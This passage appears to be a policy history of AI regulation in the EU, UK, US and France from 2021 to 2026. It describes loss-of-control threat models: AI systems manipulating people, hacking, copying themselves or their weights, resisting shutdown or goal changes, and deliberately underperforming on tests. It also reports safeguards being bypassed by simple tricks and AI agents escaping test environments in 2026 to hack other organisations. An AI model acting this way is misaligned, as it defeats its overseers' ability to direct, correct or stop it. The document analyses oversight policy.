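5. **Assess conformity.** It checks its own work against these requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the tool in a public database.

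After the sale, the company would have to monitor the tool and report serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights within 15 days. It could be fined up to €30 million or 6% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for breaking the data rules. An employer would have lighter duties, mainly following the instructions, watching for problems and keeping the logs. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000.

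These duties are well timed, since a biased ranking is easier to fix before hundreds of employers buy the tool. The last step is weak because no outside body would check a hiring tool. The Commission reserved independent assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it. A company that followed approved European technical standards would also be presumed to have complied, which gives considerable influence to the private bodies that write those standards. A rejected applicant would have no right under the proposal to complain or to get an explanation, and would have to rely on data protection or discrimination law, often without knowing that software had produced the ranking.

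### A model with no fixed purpose

The Commission's method works much less well for a model that can do many things. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. Customers could use it to summarise documents, translate, write code or assess a CV, and OpenAI did not have to choose one of these as the model's purpose. A developer could probably avoid the high-risk class by forbidding customers to use the model for hiring.

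Another firm that built a hiring tool on the model would become the provider. It would have to vouch for training data it had never seen and explain the behaviour of a system it could not inspect, while the company that developed the model and knew most about it would have the fewest duties.

An employer might also paste CVs into a general chatbot. The Commission proposed that anyone who changed the purpose of a *high-risk* system should take over the provider's duties, but the chatbot would not have been high-risk before this use, so arguably nobody would have had to assess the use.

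Some dangers, such as the ability to write malware or a tendency to resist correction, also depend more on the model itself than on what it is sold for. The proposal would require a stop procedure for software that ranks CVs, but not for a far more capable model with no high-risk purpose.

This gap was more excusable in 2021 than it looks now, because most of the documented harm came from particular uses and few people had access to general models. Rules on use would be necessary anyway, since the same model is much more dangerous in a hospital than in a poetry class. EU legislators kept the risk classes and later added separate rules for general-purpose models.

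### How much the EU's legal powers explain

The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and they give it no general power over AI or public safety. The Commission relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. For police use of biometric identification, it also relied on the EU's power over data protection.

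The courts enforce this limit. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that banned most tobacco advertising. The ban extended to ashtrays and parasols in cafés, which the court found did nothing to help trade across borders. Legislators may aim for a high level of health or safety under Article 114, but they must also remove a real obstacle in the market. A common set of checks that lets a company sell its hiring tool in every member state easily meets this condition. However, a harmonised law usually prevents a country from imposing stricter rules on the same matter.

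Another treaty article leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The American national security commission's report dealt with intelligence agencies and rival powers, and the European Commission therefore could not have turned a European version of it into law. The treaties are probably a large part of why hostile states hardly feature in the proposal.

The Commission had an alternative to the product safety model it chose for the AI Act. In December 2020 it had proposed the Digital Services Act under Article 114, which it also used as a legal basis for the AI Act. That proposal imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, which must assess the "systemic risks" their services create. The Commission could similarly have based AI developers' duties on the scale or capability of their models. Its impact assessment for the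 AI Act instead compared a voluntary label, separate laws for each sector, rules for high-risk uses and rules for all AI. None of these options depended on how capable a system was.

The Commission probably chose a product-safety approach more for convenience than out of legal necessity. The EU had used CE marks, technical standards and national inspectors for decades, and companies knew the system. The approach also fit the Commission's view of danger. If harm comes from a faulty tool that does a particular job, it makes sense to test the tool for that job before anyone buys it. If the Commission had taken loss of control seriously in 2021, Article 114 would not have stopped it from regulating the most capable models, since EU legislators relied on the same article to regulate them in 2024.

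## Loss of control enters British and American documents, 2023–2024

About two years after the Commission's proposal, British and American officials began to treat a model's capability as a danger in itself. In March 2023 the British government mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence only briefly, in a text box. By the end of the year it had hosted an international summit on the most capable models and opened an institute to test them, and the White House had ordered developers of such models to report to the government. Fear of losing control partly motivated all these steps, although officials usually put misuse first.

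### The white paper of March 2023

The UK government published its delayed white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. It asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own sectors: AI systems should be safe, secure and robust; they should be appropriately transparent and explainable; they should treat people fairly; someone should be accountable for them; and people should be able to contest harmful decisions.

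The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to give regulators a duty to "have due regard" to them later, but only if monitoring showed it was necessary. They ruled out a new AI regulator and acknowledged that their approach would initially create no new rights or routes to redress. If a lender refused someone a loan because of a biased model, that person would still have to rely on equality or data protection law.

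Ministers wanted to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. Like the Commission's reliance on "intended purpose", this approach is weak when a single model does many jobs. Officials saw this problem but worried that putting too much responsibility on the few companies that build such models would hamper innovation.

The paper illustrates the risks with six invented scenarios, including pornographic deepfakes, a loan model trained on biased data and phishing by unskilled hackers. The scenario closest to a machine acting on its own involves an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity it found online, which is an ordinary reliability problem. Existential risk appears beside biosecurity in a box on risk assessment, as an example of the "high impact but low probability" risks that a central team should monitor. The 2021 strategy had given existential risk more prominence.

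Ministers changed their emphasis within months, partly in response to warnings from the companies whose models worried them. A week before the white paper, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met all three that month and in June announced a summit. The government also created a Frontier AI Taskforce, which received £100 million according to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Announces Major Initiatives in Artificial Intelligence Policy*.

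### The conditions for losing control

A week before the summit, UK officials explained the danger in *Frontier AI*, a government discussion paper on capabilities and risks. They used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. A notice at the front states that the paper is not a government policy position and does not represent the views of its eight expert reviewers. The reviewers included Paul Christiano, known for his work on alignment, and Arvind Narayanan, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI.

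Officials grouped the dangers under three headings. Societal harms covered false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deliberate disinformation. The third heading was loss of control, which they thought could happen in two ways.

One way people could lose control is gradually, as organisations hand over decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective than people. Users also tend to overestimate how reliable AI is. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, taking back control becomes more expensive. Society might then drift in a direction nobody chose, and as with climate change, the drift could be hard to stop even if many people noticed it. This starts as institutional failure, because it can happen without any AI system resisting people.

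The other way is for AI systems to increase their own influence. Officials thought that this would lead to catastrophe only under certain conditions:

1. The system is disposed to reduce human control, either because somebody instructs it to or because it has unintended goals that more influence would serve.
2. It is capable of succeeding despite countermeasures, for instance by manipulating people, hacking computers or copying itself across the internet.
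3. It has been given, or manages to gain, some control over systems with large effects, such as military or financial ones.

Separating these conditions is useful because they suggest different remedies. Better training methods might deal with the disposition, and tests can check for the capabilities. A government could also forbid organisations to put AI in charge of weapons or payment systems, though this would not stop a system that could hack into them.

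Officials found only early signs of the capabilities. In one study they cited, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favored one view, and afterwards they agreed with that view considerably more often. The study is decent evidence that writing tools can shift opinions, but it only weakly supports the claim that a model could manipulate the people overseeing it. No AI system at the time could survive and spread online by itself, and AI agents often got stuck in loops.

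The UK government called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Many experts thought it very unlikely, while some believed AI development was heading there by default. Officials did not try to settle this, but made the modest and fairly defensible argument that the risks needed more research however likely they were.

Officials also listed conditions that could make many of the risks worse. One was that a developer, like a company that emits carbon, doesn't bear the full cost of the harm it causes, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Another was competitive pressure, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had described in 2019.

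### What the Bletchley summit covered

Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), said the summit would focus on only two of the three categories of risk, misuse and loss of control, because these were most likely to arise at the frontier of AI and needed an urgent international conversation. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national policies and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

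The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the summit, is broader. It first lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and several other concerns, and calls them "critically important". It then says that substantial risks at the frontier of AI might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The signatories were especially concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

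An "issue of control" could mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to a system that nobody can stop. This vague wording probably helped the United States, China, India, France and Kenya to sign the same text. It commits them to cooperate on research and build their own policies, which may differ with national circumstances, but it imposes no specific rules. Still, by signing it, both China and the United States endorsed the idea that a highly capable model could unintentionally cause catastrophic harm.

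Ministers were more pointed in a statement to Parliament on 9 November, saying that participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and possible leaps in capability as "particularly pressing" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023).

A smaller group agreed that governments as well as developers should help to test the next generation of models, before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies in this group, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had signed the declaration but was not in this group.

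### The AI Safety Institute

Britain had already planned a body for this work. Sunak had announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. The institute launched on the second day of the summit and put the Taskforce "on a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the institute took over only the Taskforce's safety research and testing, while the technology ministry remained responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. This separation was sensible because an organisation that promotes AI has some reason to overlook its faults.

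In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its early tests would cover four areas:

- capabilities that help people do harm, such as advice on weapons or cyberattacks;
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and loss of privacy;
- the strength of a model's safeguards and security;
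- loss of control, including the ability to deceive operators, replicate autonomously or adapt when people try to intervene.

The institute might also track whether AI could help to build more powerful AI. Most of the tests for loss of control covered the capabilities in the discussion paper's second condition. These capabilities are easier to test than a disposition, because a model can show in a test that it can copy itself, but good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that it will behave well elsewhere.

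The UK government said that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily. If it found a dangerous capability, it could advise the developer and warn the rest of government, but it could not stop a release.

In May 2024 the institute published its first results, from tests of five unnamed models. Several had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five. Two could complete short tasks as agents, such as simple software problems, but could not plan and carry out longer ones. These results supported the concern about misuse much more than the concern about loss of control.

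### The government's response of February 2024

In February 2024, the UK government answered 409 written responses to the white paper with *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which again divided the risks into three categories. The third was now called "autonomy risks". A footnote records that it was previously called loss of control, but the document does not explain the change. The new name is less alarming. It is also broader, because a system can act with little supervision long before anyone loses control of it.

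| Category | Main instruments | Money named under that heading |
|---|---|---|
| Societal harms | Guidance on AI in hiring; algorithmic transparency records from all government departments; bills on competition and data protection; talks on copyright | £290 million for AI skills and talent since 2018; £21 million for AI diagnosis in the health service; £3.8 billion for further and higher education in general |
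| Misuse | Existing laws on elections, online safety and national security; a review of criminal law; screening of orders for synthetic DNA; cybersecurity guidelines | None |
| Autonomy risks | Testing by the AI Safety Institute; possible future duties on developers | None |

Societal harms took up most of this part of the response, but many of the remedies were guidance or consultations. A working group of AI developers and copyright holders had failed to agree on even a voluntary code. The firmest new step was to require departments to publish how and why they use algorithms in decisions, which had been voluntary. The societal harms included biased automated decisions, yet the data protection bill would allow organisations to make significant decisions without human involvement in more situations. People could still contest a decision or ask for a human to intervene.

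Existing law covered misuse better than any other AI risk, mainly because fraud, foreign interference and the abuse of intimate images were already crimes. For example, the Online Safety Act 2023 gave online services new duties to tackle attempts by foreign states to manipulate British politics. Ministers could apply such laws to AI without first deciding how dangerous the technology was.

Autonomy risks got only two paragraphs of their own. The lack of a funding figure is misleading, however, because the institute that would do the testing had grown out of the £100 million Taskforce. The institute, AISI, later reported funding of £66 million a year. It also tested for misuse and societal harms, so these figures don't show how much the government spent on loss of control.

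The response also announced more than £100 million of spending, mostly on research and adoption and separate from the Taskforce's money. Nine research hubs received £80 million to apply AI to problems from healthcare to electronics, while £10 million went to helping regulators understand AI and £9 million to a research partnership with the United States. In 2023 the government had also committed over £1.5 billion to public supercomputers. Safety researchers need such machines, but they could also be used to train the most capable models, which the government was worried about.

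The staff figures are better evidence of a change in priorities. In February 2023 about 20 people in the technology ministry worked on AI. By the end of the year there were over 160, in a new AI policy directorate and the institute, and ministers planned for more than 270 in 2024. Although the total includes people working on ordinary regulation and adoption, an eightfold increase within a year is a much firmer commitment than the two unfunded actions on long-term risk in the 2021 strategy.

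#### The case for binding rules

The UK government had also changed its view of developers. It now admitted that companies building highly capable general-purpose systems had the least clear legal responsibilities, even though their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. It expected that every country would eventually need binding rules.

Its main illustration is an invented accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, which buys a recruitment tool from another British company, which built it on a foreign company's model. Because the model learned from biased employment records, the tool unfairly rejects an applicant, Ms Smith. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable, although it is the least able of the three companies to fix the model. The European Commission had left the same gap in 2021. Duties on the original developer would help Ms Smith and could also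 require tests for loss of control, so concerns about bias and loss of control supported the same reform.

Officials suggested that the rules might apply to models above a threshold based on both the computing power used in training and results on tests of risky capabilities. The duties could cover transparency, risk management and corporate governance. Officials also asked at what stage it might be necessary to pause a model's development, a step no earlier British strategy had considered.

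Ministers would legislate only if they concluded that existing measures and legal powers were inadequate, that some developers might not honour voluntary commitments, and that a law would reduce the risk significantly without unduly harming innovation or competition. The institute might produce the evidence for such a law, but it relied on the companies that the law would restrict to give it access voluntarily. Sunak lost power in July 2024. The new Labour government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of the year.

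### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. It has long parts on workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Loss of control comes in through the definition of a **dual-use foundation model**. Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of how a model might do so:

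- making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many targets;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The first two examples clearly describe people misusing a model, but the third doesn't specify who evades control. It could be a system that hides its behaviour from its developers, or a criminal who uses AI to avoid detection. The system seems the more natural reading, because the order's testing provisions for developers also mention "self-replication". A model with safeguards still meets the definition, which makes sense because users can often remove or get around them.

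Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies that were developing these models or intended to. They had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and security, who held each model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and the results of tests in which people try to make it misbehave.

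#### The computing threshold

Before training a model, a developer cannot be sure what it will be able to do. So until officials devised a better test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

A common rule of thumb shows roughly what this means:

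training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵, so the general threshold was probably aimed at the next generation of models.

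Owners of computing clusters also had to report if a cluster could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, though in practice it would take longer because chips rarely run at full speed.

Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but it is a rough guide to danger. Better algorithms can produce the same capability with less computing, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models over time. A large model may also turn out to be harmless. These errors matter less than they would under a ban, because the order imposed a reporting duty and didn't forbid anyone to train or release a model.

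#### What the order produced

The White House also announced an American AI Safety Institute. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, from the Center for AI Safety, described it as part of NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million in 2024, far less than its British counterpart had. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. It and the British institute then jointly tested one model from each company on biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The last of these is somewhat relevant to loss of control, because an AI system that can do AI research might speed up the development of its successors.

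In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office.

### The Gladstone report

The State Department began studying extreme AI risks before the White House or Downing Street made them prominent. In November 2022 it gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. The department's bureau for arms control and non-proliferation wanted to know how advanced AI might threaten national security. Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall wrote the report, *Defense in Depth*, which became public in March 2024.

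The report identified two sources of danger, weaponisation and loss of control. People could use AI for biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to direct swarms of robots. If developers kept using current techniques, systems more capable than people might be impossible to control and might act against humans by default. The report said that competition between laboratories made both dangers worse and that, in the worst case, advanced AI could threaten human extinction.

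They spent more than a year on the work and spoke to over 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. These conversations were a good way to learn about worries that staff would not express publicly, such as weak security at their own laboratories, but a poor way to measure the risk. Some employees informally put the chance of an AI incident with global and irreversible effects in 2024 at between 4% and 20%. The report warned that these figures were probably biased, and outsiders cannot check how the interviewees were chosen. No such incident happened that year, but someone who believed the 4% figure would have expected that too.

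#### A cap on training

The paper proposed far stricter measures than Biden's order. Congress would create an agency to license advanced AI and make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. The paper suggested setting this cap just above the amount used to train the leading models of the day. The agency could raise it as evidence of safety improved, or lower it if dangerous capabilities appeared. Developers would still need permission to train and release powerful models below the cap.

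They also asked the government to tighten controls on AI chips, put more public money into alignment research, and consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

A cap would directly address the race, since no company would have to fear that an American rival was training a larger model. It would do less about foreign rivals, which is one reason for the chip controls. It would also become easier to evade as algorithms improved, and the government might forbid a useful and harmless model while permitting a smaller, more dangerous one. The argument for accepting these drawbacks depends heavily on how likely loss of control is, and the report's evidence on that point was weak.

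#### The department's distance

The report opens with a notice that it does not reflect the views of the State Department or the American government. An official repeated this to CNN and confirmed that the department had commissioned the work. Asked about the report, the White House pointed to Biden's order. Gregory Allen, an AI specialist at the think tank CSIS, told Time magazine that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the cap.

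He was right. Congress created neither the agency nor the cap. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time and recommended monitoring instead. Some policies resembled the report's milder proposals, including tighter chip controls, testing by the new institute and funding for safety research. But officials had begun most of these before the report appeared, so it had little to do with them.

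Four senators came closer to its approach in April 2024. Their framework would have required a licence to release the most capable models, using the same 10²⁶ threshold as Biden's order. However, they designed it around biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats and left out loss of control. It did not become law either.

### Did these documents distract from present harms?

More than 100 trade unions, charities and researchers signed an open letter to Sunak calling the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity. They said it gave large technology companies a central place and marginalised the workers and communities that AI already affected. They argued that the harm was happening now to people whom an algorithm had fired or refused a loan.

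The UK government replied that other bodies were dealing with those harms. It said it did not mean to minimise bias, misinformation or job losses, but that repeating existing international work at the summit would be wasteful. This is a reasonable argument about the summit, which could not cover everything in two days with about 100 participants. It is less convincing about domestic policy, because the work ministers pointed to was the white paper, whose principles nobody could enforce.

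The American government's answer also included present harms. Kamala Harris, the vice-president, said in London on the first day of the summit that these could be existential for the people who suffered them, and gave the example of an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. Biden's order covered both kinds of danger. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affected people's rights or safety, monitor it and offer affected people a human review where practicable. Agencies that had not complied by December would generally have to stop using the system. These rules went well beyond the non-binding *Blueprint* of 2022 and were stricter than anything Biden's order required of a company with a potentially uncontrollable model.

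Spending is the best evidence for the objection. The British government gave its Taskforce £100 million and offered regulators £10 million to prepare for AI in all their sectors. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because regulators already had budgets and staff, while the Taskforce started from almost nothing. It still suggests that the government directed new money to the new concern.

It is harder to show that present harms would have received more attention if British ministers had not made loss of control a priority. They had decided against new legislation before then, in the white paper. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments don't show what happens inside a ministry, where staff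 and parliamentary time are limited, but by the end of 2024 Britain had passed no general AI law against either kind of danger.

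## General-purpose AI in European Union law and French policy, 2023–2026

Unlike Britain, the European Union passed a general AI law in 2024. The AI Act keeps the risk classes from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which sort AI systems by use. It also gives developers of the most capable models duties that apply however the models are used. France tried to keep those duties out of the law, and in 2025 it hosted a summit that gave loss of control little attention. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, and the Commission had to work out whether the new rules covered them.

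### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The 2021 proposal for the AI Act largely left out models with no fixed purpose. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament pressed for duties on the companies that develop such models. Negotiators for Parliament, the national governments and the Commission agreed on a text on 9 December 2023, and the Act came into force on 1 August 2024.

Legislators defined a **general-purpose AI model** as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its provider must normally document it, publish a summary of its training data, and give firms that build products on it, such as hiring tools, information to help them understand how it works.

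Heavier duties apply to models with **systemic risk**. The law defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition mentions the market because the law is based on the EU's internal market powers.

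Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. A company can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary as algorithms and chips improve, but it was still 10²⁵ in July 2026.

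Article 55 gives the providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattacks.

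Recital 110 of the AI Act gives the Act's fullest account of where systemic risk comes from. Recitals are numbered explanations before the articles of an EU law, which courts use to interpret the articles but which impose no duties themselves. Recital 110 mentions intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU had signed five weeks before negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The recital also lists weapons, cyberattacks, bias, disinformation and models that copy themselves or train other models.

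In 2019 the European Commission's expert group moved self-improving AI to a footnote. In 2024 the EU's AI Act, which is backed by fines, included uncontrolled AI among its official reasons, though the wording was as vague as in the Bletchley Declaration.

### What the Code of Practice asks about loss of control

Article 55 does not specify how to test a model or how much risk is acceptable. The Commission therefore appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

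According to CSET, the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires providers of models with systemic risk to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. All except loss of control mostly involve people using a model to do harm. Providers must also look for other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but discrimination is not on the compulsory list. An earlier draft had included it, and some of the legislators who negotiated the Act objected to its removal.

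The code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For this risk, a signatory has to do the following:

1. **Describe how it could happen.** The company develops scenarios based on what the model can do (such as automating AI research), how it tends to behave (such as resisting changes to its goals) and which tools it can use.
2. **Test the model.** Evaluators try to bring out its full abilities, because a model might deliberately do badly in a test. The company normally has to involve independent evaluators as well.
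3. **Set limits in advance.** The company defines levels of risk in measurable terms, decides which are unacceptable and leaves a margin for error.
4. **Decide whether to continue.** It may go on developing, releasing or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and test again, or hold the model back.
5. **Report to the AI Office.** It explains its decision in a report on the model and later reports serious incidents. It has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

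The security measures also treat the model as a possible insider threat. For example, a company should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can access.

This is far more than any earlier European document asked of a developer that was worried about losing control. The code's main weakness is that each company sets its own limits. Two companies could find the same tendency to resist shutdown in equally capable models and make opposite decisions, and both might comply with the code. That was partly unavoidable in 2025, because nobody had a reliable test for this tendency, so nobody knew where to set a common limit.

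The AI Office can challenge a company's judgement, but it needs expert staff to do so. Shortly before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

### France's case against binding model rules

In November 2023, with negotiations on the Act nearly over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper against binding rules for models. They argued that the risk lay in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, much as the Commission had in 2021. They proposed that developers describe each model's abilities and limits in a public "model card" and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

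France also had an interest in protecting Mistral AI, which three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta had founded in Paris in April 2023. It was one of the few European firms that built large language models. The Villani report had treated dependence on American technology as a danger in itself, and Mistral offered a possible alternative. After the deal on the AI Act, Macron warned that if Europe regulated faster and harder than its competitors, it would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

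This case is most persuasive on fixed costs. A company with a few dozen employees might have to write much the same safety framework as Google, so the rules could strengthen the firms that France wanted to depend on less. There was also little evidence for loss of control in 2023, when even the British government called the risk hypothetical.

The costs of the rules fall on few companies. A training run of 10²⁵ operations probably cost more than ten million euros in 2024, and a company that can pay for one can afford to test the result. Many smaller European firms build products on other companies' models, and they benefit when the original developer is accountable for its work. Critics also pointed out that Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had campaigned against the rules, had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. In February 2024, a few weeks after national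 governments approved the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which weakened the argument that lighter rules would make Europe independent.

France lost on the main point, since the duties are binding. It had more success on how companies show compliance, because they can use a code they helped to draft.

### The 2024 commission and INESIA

In September 2023 the French government set up the French Artificial Intelligence Commission to update its AI strategy. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, chaired it. Its members included Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The commission's report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), asked for about €5 billion a year for five years, mostly for training, computing power, research and investment in companies. The members worried most about the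 danger that France would fall behind and become poorer and more dependent.

Catastrophic risk was a minor part of this plan. The commission warned against both excessive pessimism and excessive optimism, and expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. It wanted France to get better at evaluating AI systems and proposed a world organisation for AI. Either could have helped with loss of control, but the commission's large spending proposals were for other things. The commission did not repeat Villani's claim that every European expert agreed with him about autonomous AI, though its priorities were similar to his.

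On 31 January 2025 the French government announced INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI and making it secure. It brings together the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, the unit that analyses online platforms for regulators. Its tasks are to study systemic risks to national security, help regulators apply the AI Act, and test the performance and reliability of models.

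The government did not create a new legal body, and INESIA's four members already had other work. INESIA was therefore a much weaker commitment than Britain's institute, which had its own staff and tens of millions of pounds a year. Still, it gave French officials somewhere to test advanced models, and the LNE had long experience of testing other products. The arrangement could work well if ministers gave the members enough money and staff for the extra work.

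### From the Paris summit to the Paris Call

Macron hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair and Bouverot as his envoy. It followed the summits at Bletchley and in Seoul, but the organisers dropped "safety" from the name. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI.

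About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The signatories wanted wider access to AI, less concentrated markets, good jobs and lower energy use. They acknowledged the earlier summits' work on safety but made no new commitment about the most capable models.

The French organisers had a fair case for the wider agenda. Most countries will never train a frontier model, and their governments have more reason to worry about access, work and electricity. An agenda limited to catastrophe would have given those governments little to do. The EU had also just passed binding rules for the most capable models, so a summit was not the only place to deal with those models.

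Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity. Trade unions and charities had said the same of the Bletchley summit, for the opposite reason. The best evidence for the criticism of Paris is that the organisers largely neglected a promise made in Seoul in May 2024, when 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the Paris summit. Several companies, including Mistral, missed the deadline. The organisers could have made each company present its framework in public, or explain why it had none, and still have spent most of the two days on jobs and energy.

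French policy changed considerably over the next 21 months. On 9 November 2026, France, Canada, four other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, they promised to accept outside testing "where appropriate" and to warn each other about serious incidents. But they set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

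The Call adds little for OpenAI and Anthropic within the EU, because they had already signed a stricter code that normally requires outside evaluation and sets deadlines for reporting incidents. It could matter more for countries without such a law, whose governments might otherwise hear of an incident only if a company chose to publish it. It also shows how far Macron's government had moved, probably in large part because of that summer's escapes, from its 2023 position that the danger lay in the applications.

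### A delayed law with new powers

While France was changing its position, the EU postponed much of the original Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, delays the high-risk rules by more than a year for the listed uses. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* set out the changes. The main dates are now:

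| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
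| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as machinery |

The postponement reverses the order in which the EU recognised the dangers. Negotiators added the model rules late, against French opposition, yet these rules took effect first. The rules on hiring tools, which the Commission designed the Act to cover, will not apply until more than six years after it proposed them. Companies and national authorities had complained, with reason, that the technical standards were not ready, but the delay means that the high-risk rules will not help a job applicant whom a biased tool rejects in 2026.

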